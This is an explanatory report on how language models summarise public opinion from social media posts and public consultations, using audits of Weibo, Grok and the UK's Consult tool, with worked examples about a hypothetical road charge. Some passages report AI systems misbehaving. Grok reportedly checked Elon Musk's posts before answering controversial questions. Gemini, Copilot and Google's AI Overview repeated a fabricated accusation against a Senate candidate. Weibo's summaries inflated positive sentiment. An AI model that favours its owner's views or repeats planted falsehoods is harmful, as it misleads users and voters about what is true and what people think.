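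These scores may overstate the models' ability. The models received notes about the platform, the topic and recent events, and some notes hinted at the answer. For a poll about whether users felt threatened by AI replacing their jobs, one note mentioned that layoffs were fuelling job insecurity. Mao and colleagues also filtered out highly controversial polls, which are often the ones a government or campaign would care about. The results show only how the users who chose to vote were divided, which may differ from what the public thought.

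Answers from memory are particularly risky for measuring change. In one MindVote poll, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly predicted that Reddit users had quickly adopted the name "X" for Twitter. Updates to a model can also create false trends. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) asked three versions of GPT-3.5 to rate, as men would, how harmful various claims about Black Americans were. The average rating rose by about two points between the June 2023 and January 2024 versions. An analyst who didn't know about the updates could have mistaken this rise for a change in men's opinions.

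### Finding out whether the posts affected the answer

A model that receives posts can still draw on its memory, as GPT-4o seems to have done in Cerina's polls. If it writes "residents worry about the cost of the road charge", readers cannot tell from the sentence whether the claim comes from the posts or from what people usually say about road charges.

An analyst can test whether a model's answer depends on the posts it was given by removing them and asking the same question again. If the answer barely changes, the posts may have had little influence, or what the model remembers may match them. Reversing the balance of opinion in the posts helps to distinguish these explanations.

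Suppose that 300 of 1,000 posts favour the charge and 700 oppose it. The analyst draws two sets of 400 posts, one with the same 30% in favour and one with 70%, and asks the model what share of each set is in favour.

| Posts supplied | True share in favour | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 120 in favour, 280 against | 30% | 35% |
| 280 in favour, 120 against | 70% | 55% |
| None | – | 40% |

The percentage in the posts changed by 40 points, but the model's answer changed by only 20. This would happen if the model gave equal weight to the posts and to a remembered figure of 40%. If it had relied only on the posts, its answer would have changed by 40 points. Answers vary between runs, so the analyst should repeat each version several times.

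Misreading the posts can produce the same pattern. A model that correctly labelled 70% of supportive posts but also labelled 20% of opposing ones as supportive would give the same answers of 35% and 55%. The analyst could find these errors by checking the labels by hand. The analyst could also replace the road charge with an invented scheme, which can't have appeared in the model's training data. If the answer then moves by the full 40 points, memory probably caused the original pattern.

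To test a written summary, the analyst can remove every post that mentions cost. If the summary still reports that residents are worried about cost, the model didn't get that claim from the posts.

Mao and colleagues ran a similar test but removed the background notes rather than posts. Scores fell by 5.9% on average. Without the notes, o3 still scored about 0.85, compared with 0.701 for an equal split, so most of its advantage over an equal split came from the poll's wording and what it had learned in training.

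## Studies of summaries that platforms already publish

Outsiders can sometimes compare a platform's summary with the posts behind it, but they usually can't swap or remove posts to see how the summary changes, because the platform controls its model's input. Weibo made such a comparison possible in 2024 when it added AI summaries to some trending hashtags. It described them as summaries of users' posts, but Liu and Zhang noticed that each one drew on only a small selection of posts, which they could collect.

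### How Weibo's summaries became more positive

Liu and Zhang started with 11,628 hashtags from Weibo's hot search list in November 2024. They retrieved summaries for 2,421 of these, along with the 22,172 posts that Weibo's system had drawn on. They also collected 644,485 posts from the week around each hashtag's last appearance on the list. On average, the system used about nine posts per hashtag, out of 266.

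A program then scored the sentiment of every text on a scale that runs from about −2 (negative) to 2 (positive).

| Texts | Average sentiment | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 | – |
| Posts that Weibo's system chose | 0.45 | +0.06 |
| Summaries | 1.04 | +0.59 |

The total shift was 0.65, and about nine tenths of it came from how the summaries were written. Even if Weibo had chosen posts that perfectly matched the whole conversation, its summaries would probably still have been much more positive than the posts.

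Liu and Zhang tested both steps for each hashtag with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether a set of scores tends to lie above or below a given value. For 80% of hashtags, the scores of all posts differed significantly from the typical score of the chosen posts. For 64%, the chosen posts' scores differed significantly from the summary's score. Liu and Zhang compared these figures with the 5% they would expect by chance.

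That comparison makes the evidence on choosing posts look stronger than it is. A typical score calculated from only nine posts is imprecise, but the test treats it as exact. A rough calculation suggests that even if Weibo had picked nine of a hashtag's 266 posts at random, the test would have found a significant difference around 70% of the time.

The average gaps are better evidence. If Weibo had chosen posts at random, overly positive and overly negative selections would nearly cancel out over 2,421 hashtags, typically leaving a gap of less than 0.01. The actual gap of 0.06 suggests a real but small preference for positive posts. Timing could explain part of it, since the full set includes posts from up to three days after a hashtag last trended, some of which may not have been available to Weibo's system. For the writing step, the gap of 0.59 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.62,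 so chance can't explain it.

Liu and Zhang noticed that the system tended to choose posts from verified institutions and accounts with many followers, which they think explains its preference for positive posts. This is plausible, since a hospital's official account is unlikely to post complaints about the hospital's waiting times. But they give no figures for how often the system chose posts from such accounts.

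The audit also suggests that China's political setting could have influenced how Weibo trained its model and designed the summaries. The Chinese government has long regulated online discussion and promotes "positive energy" and a "clear and bright cyberspace". The audit can't separate such influences from a general tendency of language models to soften negative emotions, which some models also did in laboratory tests. Summaries on American or European platforms may not have the same slant.

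### What the higher scores might mean

The program may score polished summaries differently from casual posts that convey the same feelings. For example, it might score "Users expressed concern and hoped for improvements" as mildly positive, even if the conversation being summarized was furious. The narrow confidence interval does not rule this out, because the same error could affect every summary.

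Researchers could check this by having people summarise the same posts and scoring those summaries with the same program. If the human-written summaries also averaged about 1.04, the program would be the likely cause.

Another possibility is that Weibo's model exaggerated whichever mood was more common in each set of posts. Sample sizes in a later part of the audit imply that about 1,570 summaries were positive and 640 were negative. If each summary doubled the average score of its posts, so that 0.5 became 1 and −0.5 became −1, the overall average would rise from 0.39 to 0.78, even though the model had exaggerated both moods equally. Separate results for cheerful and angry topics would show how much of the shift came from this exaggeration.

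The summaries followed the mood of each topic to some extent. Posts under hashtags with negative summaries scored 1.12 points lower than posts under hashtags without summaries, and those under hashtags with positive summaries scored 0.46 points higher. A reader who saw a negative summary could reasonably conclude that people were unhappy.

Even if the summaries were too positive, they may have reported people's stances correctly. They could also have misled readers by leaving some stances out. After a flood, for example, a summary might describe users thanking rescuers but omit those who blamed officials for the lack of a warning. Liu and Zhang measured only sentiment, so their audit can't show whether the summaries misstated or omitted any stances.

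The data also come from an early version of the feature. Weibo may have changed its model or how it chooses posts since November 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the summaries it publishes today.

### No detectable effect on later posts

Because only some hashtags had summaries, Liu and Zhang could test whether the summaries affected what people posted afterwards. They compared 2,209 hashtags with summaries to 2,728 without, before and after each hashtag's last appearance on the hot search list. If positive summaries made users more positive, sentiment should have risen more under hashtags with positive summaries than under hashtags with none. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the summaries. Sentiment in the two groups had followed similar paths beforehand, which supports the assumption.

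Sentiment rose by 0.041 points less under hashtags with positive summaries than under hashtags without summaries (standard error 0.041), and by 0.013 points more under hashtags with negative summaries (standard error 0.059). Neither difference was statistically significant, and an average effect much larger than 0.1 in either direction is unlikely. Matching similar hashtags, or excluding those that had trended more than once, made little difference.

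Liu and Zhang suggest that few people read the summaries. The feature worked only in Weibo's mobile app, where users had to open a hashtag, scroll down to a collapsed summary and click on it. Those who did could also read many other posts, and may have noticed mainly the parts of the summary that fitted their existing views.

An average over all posters would hide an effect on a few readers. If 2% of posters had read a summary and it made their posts 0.5 points more positive, the average would rise by only 0.01, which is far too small for this study to detect. The study also couldn't detect changes in people who read a summary but didn't post. By May 2025, Weibo had added the summaries to its website as a tab in search results, so they may now have more readers and more influence.

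### Grok, Reddit Answers and Primer

There appears to be no independent audit of how well Grok, the chatbot built into X, summarises discussions there. X launched Grok's "Stories" for paying subscribers in May 2024 with the invitation "See what the world is talking about" (*Grok AI Starts Summarizing News for X Stories Feature*, 2024). But Grok drew on popular posts, so its summaries could show at most what was popular on X.

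Columbia Journalism Review says these summaries captured public sentiment on current events but also promoted false news stories. Gizmodo's *The Most Embarrassing Blunders From Elon Musk’s Attempt at AI-Generated News* reports that Grok often turned users' jokes into headlines. A model that mistakes a joke for news could also mistake a sarcastic post for a sincere opinion, though newer versions of Grok may do better.

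On its help page about Grok, X says that the chatbot decides whether to search public posts and the web. An answer about what people on X think of a road charge could therefore come from recent posts, news articles or the model's training data. X warns that Grok may "missummarize", but the page doesn't explain how Grok selects from the posts it finds.

The choice of posts could also favour particular people. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Simon Willison found that Grok was checking posts by Elon Musk, X's owner, before answering controversial questions. A summary of public opinion that started by checking Musk's posts would give one user enormous weight.

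X has published its instructions for a related feature, "Explain this post", and *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reprints them. They tell Grok to leave out "the obvious or simple reactions" and to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary". These instructions may suit an explanation of a single post, but if X also used them for summaries of discussions, Grok could omit the most common opinions, which are often simple reactions.

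Research on Grok has mostly dealt with fact-checking. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 public requests to Grok from March to May 2025. Of these, 17.8% were to verify a claim and only 4.4% were to explain, summarise or translate something. Grok's replies usually reached small audiences. The paper cites a finding by Renault, Mosleh and Rand that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how well Grok reports opinions, because a chatbot could wrongly endorse a rumour and still correctly report that most people in a discussion believed it.

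Reddit Answers, launched in December 2024, responds to a question with an AI summary of relevant material on Reddit and links to posts and communities, according to Android Authority's *Reddit Answers is Reddit's answer to Google AI Overviews* (2024). The links let readers check that someone expressed an opinion, but not whether it is typical. If 495 of 500 comments criticise a phone and five praise it, a summary could be favourable and link to five genuine comments.

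Some commercial tools let customers see more of the input. Primer's *Social Media Summaries in Pulse* describes a monitoring product that summarises posts from a customer's feed. Customers can open a list of the posts that the summary cites, or a list of every post that the model analysed. With the second list, they can look for opinions that the summary left out, which readers of Reddit's links can't easily do. That list still excludes any posts that the customer's filters or the platform's limits on data access kept out of the feed.

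Primer's tool needs only 20 posts to produce a summary, and it writes a new one every ten minutes. Suppose opinion is evenly split and doesn't change, and each summary covers 20 randomly chosen posts. The share in favour would still differ by 20 percentage points or more between one summary and the next about a quarter of the time. An analyst could easily mistake this for a sudden change in opinion. Results from busy feeds would vary less, but they wouldn't be any more representative. Primer labels the feature a beta and gives no accuracy figures on the page.

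### How summaries affect readers and reviewers

Shopping sites provide better evidence of how summaries influence people. Amazon places its AI summary at the top of the review section, so readers are likely to see it first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 278 people to test whether this order matters. They showed participants Amazon's AI summaries and users' reviews, varying the order and whether each was positive or negative.

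The summaries and users' reviews both changed participants' opinions of the products, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. The order in which participants saw the two sources mattered most. The first source anchored their judgment, and only users' reviews could shift an opinion they had already formed. Participants said they preferred the reviews, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

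Amazon's summaries could therefore affect shoppers considerably if they gave complaints too much space. In Li and colleagues' tests, all 13 language models over-represented negative Amazon reviews, but Amazon may use a different model. The experiment measured the influence of summaries, not their accuracy, and the effect may be smaller for political opinions, which people may hold more firmly than opinions of a product they've just encountered.

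Summaries may also change what later customers write, although the findings are mixed. Liu and Zhang describe two studies that used the introduction of AI summaries on shopping sites as natural experiments. Alavi and Nozari found that later reviews covered a narrower range of topics, which they attribute to anchoring. Su and colleagues found that reviews became richer in content, and suggest that the summaries made reviewers feel their contributions mattered more.

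These findings can both be true. Suppose ten people review a kettle and each mentions a different feature. A summary then lists three features, and the next ten reviewers each discuss those three. The new reviews are individually richer but less diverse as a group, because they cover three features instead of ten. A later summary might then report wide agreement about those three features without showing that the earlier summary helped produce it.

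Results from video sites conflict more directly, though each summary there describes one video rather than many people's opinions. Kim and colleagues found that AI summaries increased audience engagement, especially with long or practical videos, but Wei and colleagues found that AI summaries reduced comments and upvotes.

### A planted story about a Texas candidate

Summaries that draw on live search results can also repeat planted material. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The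 analysis company Graphika and other researchers tied it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos.

On 21 October, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real Zyon Lewis had said he was not the man in the video. But that morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, also repeated it and cited pages that didn't mention the matter.

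The question was difficult because the video did contain an accusation, so a faithful answer had to mention it and explain that it came from an unverified or fake video. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, attributes the failure to a "data void", a period when people are searching for a new claim but little reliable information about it exists. Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to influence chatbots or just benefited from how they work.

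Chatbots had done better two months earlier, when NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while AI summaries above search results did worse. Journalists had had weeks to publish corrections about the monastery, but less than a day in the Texas case.

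The Texas case involved a factual claim, but a summary of opinion could fail in the same way. Suppose a campaign had used a model that morning to summarize what Texans were saying about Talarico. Popular posts would probably have included the video or reactions to it, and the summary might have included the claims that "a former student" had accused him and that many voters were angry. Removing bots would not have fixed this, because many of the angry posters could have been real people who believed the video. Suspending the original account could have made the problem harder to spot, because the fake would be gone but the reactions would remain.

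## Trials in public consultation and in setting the behaviour of AI systems

Governments use summaries to report on consultations before writing laws, and AI developers use them to help decide how their models should behave. In several of these cases, the organisers also keep a count, which readers can compare with the summary.

### Comparing a summary with Polis votes

Polis is open-source software for public consultation. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also write statements for others to vote on. The software then groups people who voted alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them.

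In 2018, about 2,000 of the 65,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to say what should change in the area. The nonprofit that maintains Polis ran the exercise with the local newspaper, and residents chose whether to take part. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude summarised the statements and votes from that exercise, though no decision depended on the experiment.

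Small and colleagues judged that the summaries matched their own analysis, but one sentence was ambiguous. Claude wrote that one group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", which could suggest that the group wasn't worried about opioids. Their example of clearer wording, that the group mostly agreed with statements expressing concern, means nearly the opposite. The voting data would show which is right.

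Suppose the road-charge council uses Polis, and 250 residents vote for or against the statement "The charge should apply only on weekdays".

| | Agree | Disagree | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Group B | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Everyone who voted | 180 | 70 | 72% |

These votes support a summary that says most voters want a weekday charge, but contradict one that says both groups do. The 72% also depends on group A having cast four times as many votes as group B. If the two groups were the same size, weighting them equally would reduce the figure to 60%. Small and colleagues report that some opinion groups on Polis vote more than others.

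*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* argues that tools built on statements and votes may miss the reasoning behind people's views. Language models could help capture that reasoning, but the votes can't confirm a summary's account of why people agreed.

In 2023, Small and colleagues warned that models could invent details, reflect political biases from their training data and leave out some people's perspectives. They proposed asking participants to correct the models' summaries. They also proposed having a model rate how well a summary represents each comment, so that a human editor could look at the comments with the lowest ratings. Finally, they suggested testing whether someone who had read only the summary could predict how people voted.

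In experiments, Small and colleagues also found that a model could predict participants' votes from their earlier ones, and that its confidence closely matched its accuracy. They wanted such predictions to supplement real votes, and wrote that replacing whole groups of people with simulations would be "catastrophic" for large-scale deliberation.

### What affects the votes themselves

Polis votes depend on which statements people see. Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations in *It Takes Three to Converse* and found that organisers wrote a median of 23 statements before opening the vote. Organisers also rejected 45% of the statements participants submitted in the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify by how many of the available statements people voted on. Some of the rejected statements were probably duplicates or off topic, but a summary of the votes can't include an opinion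 that nobody had the chance to vote on.

In conversations where the list of statements kept growing, the typical participant voted on only 15% of those available, so the order mattered. For most of the period since 2018, Polis has favoured statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement with unanimous support gets 121 times the priority of one with unanimous opposition, if the two are equally good at separating the groups. (A bug turned this preference off between March 2025 and July 2026.)

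About 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. "Residents broadly agreed" would therefore be true of most statements on Polis, and a useful summary has to identify those with unusually strong support.

Claims about opinion groups are less reliable than claims about vote totals. Polis sorts participants into two to five groups, so it isn't designed to find that a town is united. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily correct, but a finding that a town is split into two camps may result as much from the software as from the town's opinions.

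### Consult and cosmetic procedures in Scotland

Most government consultations ask people to answer in their own words, so there are no votes to count. Consult, the British government's tool, uses a four-step process to label the responses so they can be counted. According to DSIT, the department responsible for it, the version in use in May 2025 ran on GPT-4o.

1. The model reads the responses to a question in batches, lists the themes it finds and merges similar ones.
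2. Officials add, remove, split or combine themes.
3. The model compares every response with the final list and records which themes it raises.
4. A program counts the themes, and officials use the results to write their report.

Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures (20 December 2024 to 14 February 2025). Six officials checked the themes Consult had assigned to each response. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the officials left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses and that Consult's average F1 score was 0.76. This score combines the share of Consult's themes that the officials kept with the share of the officials' themes that Consult had found. If an official finds themes A and C and Consult finds only A, the shares are 100% and 50%, and the score is 0.67.

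Makinson and colleagues conclude that the differences had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which matters more for policy than exact counts. But on their example question, Consult and the officials had different top themes. Consult found theme A in 318 responses and theme B in 277, whereas the officials found A in 250 and B in 329. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places in the ranking.

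Consult also rarely flagged responses whose theme was missing from the list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while officials used it 793 times, though sometimes by mistake or to mark a negative response. The officials later judged that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list and were lost when people and software shortened it.

The consultation informed a bill that became law on 12 May 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Non-surgical Procedures and Functions of Medical Reviewers (Scotland) Bill queries* (2026). The evaluation compared labels, so it can't show whether any of the differences affected the law.

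### Consult and benefit reform

From March to June 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions consulted on changes to sickness and disability benefits. Its *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025) counts 47,983 responses, but only 14,763 answered the department's own questions. Another 32,788 came from a single campaigning platform, which had surveyed its members with different questions. Benefits and Work's *Green Paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics* attributes this to the department's failure to ask about some of the most important proposals, including a stricter test for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit.

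People objected to the PIP change anyway. Question 2 asked what support the government could provide for people who would lose PIP, and the most common answer was to keep the existing criteria. A multiple-choice form could easily have excluded that answer. Consult's themes included it, and the department listed it first in its published table for the question.

Publishing the counts also lets readers check the prose, which they couldn't do if the report said only "many respondents". The department writes that over half of the responses to question 2 called for keeping the criteria. Its table gives 5,917 such responses, which is 47% of the 12,526 the question received. The table's figure of 51.6% implies a total of about 11,500, perhaps because the department left some responses out of the calculation.

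The department's tables list only the ten most common themes for each question. For question 17, about how to deliver a scheme that helps disabled people at work, 64% of responses came under "Other", which combines rarer themes with answers that didn't address the question.

The government dropped the PIP change while the consultation was still open, so the finished analysis can't have caused that decision. The department says it is considering the responses as it develops its other policies. The respondents were not a random sample of claimants or the public.

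### Does Consult label responses as well as people do?

Before using Consult on all the direct responses, the department had 125 people check the tool's labels on a large share of them. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, reports in its *Consult Evaluation* (2025) that agreement, measured by F1 score, was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer and 0.710 between two reviewers. It concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

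The comparison favours Consult because the reviewers saw its labels and changed the ones they disagreed with, instead of labelling the responses from scratch. If two reviewers each changed the labels on a random 20% of responses, regardless of whether the labels were right, each would match Consult 80% of the time. Both would leave a given response unchanged only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they would match each other less often than they matched Consult. Consult would therefore seem better than a person even if many of its labels were wrong.

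The two scores also come from different stages. In the first stage, two people reviewed each response. Policy experts then gave feedback on the themes, and in the second stage only one person reviewed each response. Clearer themes might also have made reviewers agree with each other more often, but this can't be measured with one reviewer per response.

DSIT describes an earlier, much smaller test in which Consult did less well. Two policy advisers each reviewed 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the reference answers. Consult's answers matched the senior adviser's on 62% of themes, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. Consult has changed since then, so a new test in which people label responses without seeing Consult's answers would be more informative than either existing test.

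The evidence on campaign responses is particularly hard to interpret. In the first stage, Consult's F1 scores against two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, while the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the second stage, Consult scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. The Incubator treats this as encouraging but doesn't explain why the score nearly doubled.

The Incubator checked whether Consult worked less well for disabled people and found almost no difference in F1 scores between respondents who reported a disability or health condition and those who didn't. Reviewers judged that about 4.4% of responses from each group raised something missing from the list of themes. These results are reassuring for disabled people as a group, but they could hide problems for people with a particular condition.

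### Fifty thousand responses about water

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed how England and Wales regulate water companies, received over 50,000 responses to an open call for evidence that ran from 27 February to 23 April 2025. National Technology News' *Government reveals AI sped up decision to axe Ofwat* reports that Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The government said this helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

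Twenty-two hours allows about 1.6 seconds for each of 50,000 responses, which is too little time to read them. The median check in the benefits evaluation took 19 seconds. At that speed, 22 hours would cover about 4,200 responses, or 8% of the total. A random sample of that size would be enough to estimate Consult's error rate precisely, but it would be less likely to include an important argument that only one person had made.

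The speed also doesn't show that the summary influenced the decision. The commission used the responses, alongside other evidence, to inform its recommendations, and might have reached the same conclusion if officials had spent months sorting the responses by hand.

### Broad listening in Japan

In Japan, "broad listening" means using language models to organise large numbers of public comments, including social media posts that people didn't write for a consultation. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, made the idea well known when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. His team collected comments from platforms such as X and YouTube and analysed them with Talk to the City, an open-source tool. During the campaign, Anno revised his manifesto in response to public comments. He finished fifth. Tokyo's government later used broad listening when preparing its long-term strategy for 2050.

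Talk to the City uses a language model to extract the separate points from each comment. A program then places points with similar meanings close together on a map and divides them into clusters, which the model names and describes. Readers can open a cluster to see the comments its points came from.

The size of a cluster doesn't show how many people hold an opinion. If 40 people each make one point about buses and ten people each make five points about parking, the parking cluster will be larger. A cluster can also contain opposing points about the same subject. "Scrap the charge to save our shops" and "the charge will bring more people to our shops" might both go into a cluster called "effects on shops".

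This method comes closest of the civic methods described here to summarising what a population says online. It has the same problems with who posts, so Anno couldn't tell from it what Tokyo's voters as a whole wanted. Unlike Polis, it doesn't include a vote on the points it finds.

### How AI developers ask the public

AI developers have mostly asked recruited participants or their own users for opinions instead of summarising open online discussion.

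| Exercise | Who took part | Whose views it can describe |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults, recruited to resemble the population | American adults, approximately |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Over 1,000 recruited people from many countries | The participants, since they weren't a random sample of the world |
| Anthropic's interviews, published in 2026 | About 81,000 users of Claude who accepted an invitation | Claude users who were willing to be interviewed |

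In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to ask what rules an AI system should follow. Participants cast over 38,000 votes on statements written by the organisers and by each other. The researchers removed some statements, combined similar ones, and turned those with support across the opinion groups into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They trained a research version of Claude on it. In tests, this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and did about as well at language and mathematics.

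OpenAI asked participants to rank several possible answers to contested questions and explain their choices. It compared the rankings with its Model Spec and used the disagreements to propose changes. OpenAI made the final decisions, adopting some changes and rejecting others, including one that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences.

In the largest of the three exercises, Claude conducted 81,000 interviews about people's hopes and fears for AI, and models helped to sort the answers. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) had argued that language models could hold open-ended conversations with a massive number of people at once, whereas tools such as Polis reach many people by limiting what each can say. But a small team can't closely read that many interviews, so the findings depend more heavily on the models that sort them. The participants also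 already used Claude, so the findings don't represent people who avoid AI.

### How an omission could become a rule

A single principle from such an exercise can affect AI models used by millions of people. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle from the Polis exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, to encourage respect for disability rights. Anthropic might not have added it if the researchers had dropped it or merged it into a general principle about fairness.

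Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people how its chatbot should answer medical questions. Most want it to send users to a doctor. Twenty explain that they can't easily see a doctor and need a detailed answer. A language model reduces the comments to ten principles. One is "Choose the response that tells the user to see a doctor", and none includes the twenty people's point. Staff read the principles, find nothing wrong and approve them.

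During training, the chatbot writes pairs of answers, and another model picks the one that better follows the principle. Further training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. After thousands of these choices, the chatbot learns to refer people to a doctor instead of helping them in detail. If it has 100 million users and 2% of them are in the same position as the twenty, two million people will get worse answers.

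This case is invented, but each step resembles something that developers or summarising models already do. The mistake would also be hard to trace. Someone who objects to a road charge can read the council's report and complain that it ignored carers, but a chatbot user would see only an unhelpful answer, with no sign that a summary had led to it. Staff could catch the omission by reading the comments that the principles represent least well, as Small and colleagues suggest for Polis.

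### Who gets heard, and who sets the agenda

Enríquez and colleagues argue that without such tools, only a few people can take part in meaningful deliberation. A citizens' assembly usually has 50 to 200 members, and public meetings favour people with spare time and confidence. Written consultations are open to far more people, but agencies struggle to find the useful points among many repetitive comments.

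*DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026) reports that Britain's Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year, some of which receive more than 100,000 free-text responses. The department has built its own tool with Google Cloud and the Alan Turing Institute to cut the analysis from months to hours. The UK Government's *Innovation and prototyping* reports that Consult has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments.

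Whether these tools let more people be heard depends on what would happen without them. In the conventional process that Makinson and colleagues describe, officials or contractors already read every response, so Consult mainly saves time and money. The gain is larger if an agency would otherwise have read only a sample, or if lower costs lead it to hold consultations it would have skipped. DSIT expects that cheaper analysis might lead to more consultations.

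Critics object that whoever writes the summary gains power over the agenda. The choice of themes can change which demand ranks first, even if every response is labelled correctly. Suppose that among 1,000 residents, 300 want the council to scrap the road charge, 200 want an exemption for carers and 180 want one for disabled drivers, with no overlap. With three separate themes, scrapping the charge ranks first, but combining the two exemptions into one theme puts exemptions first with 380. An F1 score wouldn't show this, because it measures only how accurately responses are assigned to the themes on the list.

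Officials had this power long before language models. Scottish officials thought that Consult reduced their bias because its themes came from the responses rather than from their expectations. But a shared tool could miss the same kind of theme in every department that uses it, whereas a team that misses a theme affects only one consultation. Reviewers in the benefits evaluation added themes about three times as often as they removed them, so Consult seems more likely to omit a real theme than to produce a false one.

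Enríquez and colleagues want people to keep control of the conclusions. They distinguish between a model that finds agreement among positions people have already expressed and one that writes a consensus statement for them. The second risks replacing deliberation rather than supporting it. In practice, the two are hard to separate, because a model that merges 200 differently worded comments into one theme has also written a statement that none of the commenters made.

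Counting comments by theme can also hide important ones. If one resident points out that the charging zone would block the only route to the hospital, a program may count the comment once under "access to services", but the council needs to act on it however few people mention it. English courts expect public bodies to consider consultation responses conscientiously, and DSIT's record lists unresolved legal concerns about how to use AI while ensuring that all responses are properly read and considered.

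The Scottish officials said Consult left them more time to think about what the responses meant for policy. The extra time could help people with unusual concerns be heard, but only if officials spend some of it on the responses that rank last by frequency.

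## How to check a report before relying on it

Suppose a consultant uses a model's summary of online posts to tell a council that residents oppose a planned road charge. The claim could be wrong because of who posted, which posts the consultant obtained, how many were fake, or how the model summarised them, and no single test covers all of these.

| Possible problem | Test | The report passes if | What the test can miss |
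|---|---|---|---|
| Posters differ from residents | Ask a random sample of residents the same question in the same weeks | The two figures are close enough for the decision at hand | Errors that cancel out, and wrong reasons behind a correct total |
| The corpus lacks some posts | Compare it with what ordinary accounts see, then collect again on another date and platform | The missing posts have a similar balance of opinion, and the main findings recur | Posts that neither the accounts nor the API reached |
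| Some posts are fake | Recalculate without suspect posts, then work out the extreme cases | The main claim holds in every version | More fakes than the analyst allowed for |
| The model drops or inflates opinions | Plant opinions at known shares | They appear in proportion | Real opinions that are harder to recognise than the planted ones |
| The result depends on the run | Shuffle the posts and try other models | The main claims recur | Mistakes that all the models make |
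| Claims lack support | Trace each claim to posts and read a random sample | The posts support the claims | Opinions that the summary never mentions |
| Contributors can't find their views | Ask a random sample of contributors | Most find their main point, and no group does much worse | The views of people who don't reply |

The council should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. Otherwise it may accept whatever gap it happens to find.

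### Comparing the posts with a survey

The council can check a claim about residents by asking a probability sample of them about it. The question's wording should match how the analyst labelled the posts, and the interviews should take place in the same period as the posts. The two London polls on the vehicle charge differed in wording and date, so neither could have served as a check on the other.

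A small sample can expose a large error. In the town where 60% of residents but only 10% of posts favoured the charge, a random sample of 100 residents would have a margin of error of about 10 points, which is enough to reject both the 10% estimate and the 30% estimate from counting accounts.

Confirming that an estimate is good takes more survey respondents. Suppose the estimate from the posts is 52% support and the survey result is 55%. With 100 respondents, the estimate could be from 7 points too high to 13 points too low. With 1,000, it would probably be between 0 and 6 points too low.

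A close match on one question may be luck, so an analyst who plans to reuse a method should test it on several. If nobody has polled residents about the road charge, the analyst can apply the method to issues that have recent surveys and see how far off it usually is, though those errors are only a rough guide to its error on the road charge.

If a survey asks only whether people support the charge, the council can't use it to check the summary's account of their reasons. Adding the question "What is your main reason?" would let the council look for common arguments that are missing from the posts.

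### Whether surveys are still good enough

Surveys have serious problems of their own. Pew Research Center's response rate for telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Political Wire's *Why Polling Chaos Could Create Big Problems for Politics* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that high-quality polling has become even more expensive and difficult.

But a low response rate causes a large error only if supporters and opponents respond at very different rates. Suppose a country is evenly split, and 6.3% of supporters and 5.7% of opponents answer a poll. The poll will show 52.5% support. In the road-charge town, opponents were three and a half times as likely to post as supporters. People post about a charge because they care about it. Pollsters, however, choose whom to contact, and many of those contacted decide whether to take part before they know the subject. Surveys can underestimate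 one side's support, as they did with Donald Trump's in the 2020 presidential election, but usually by a few points rather than 50.

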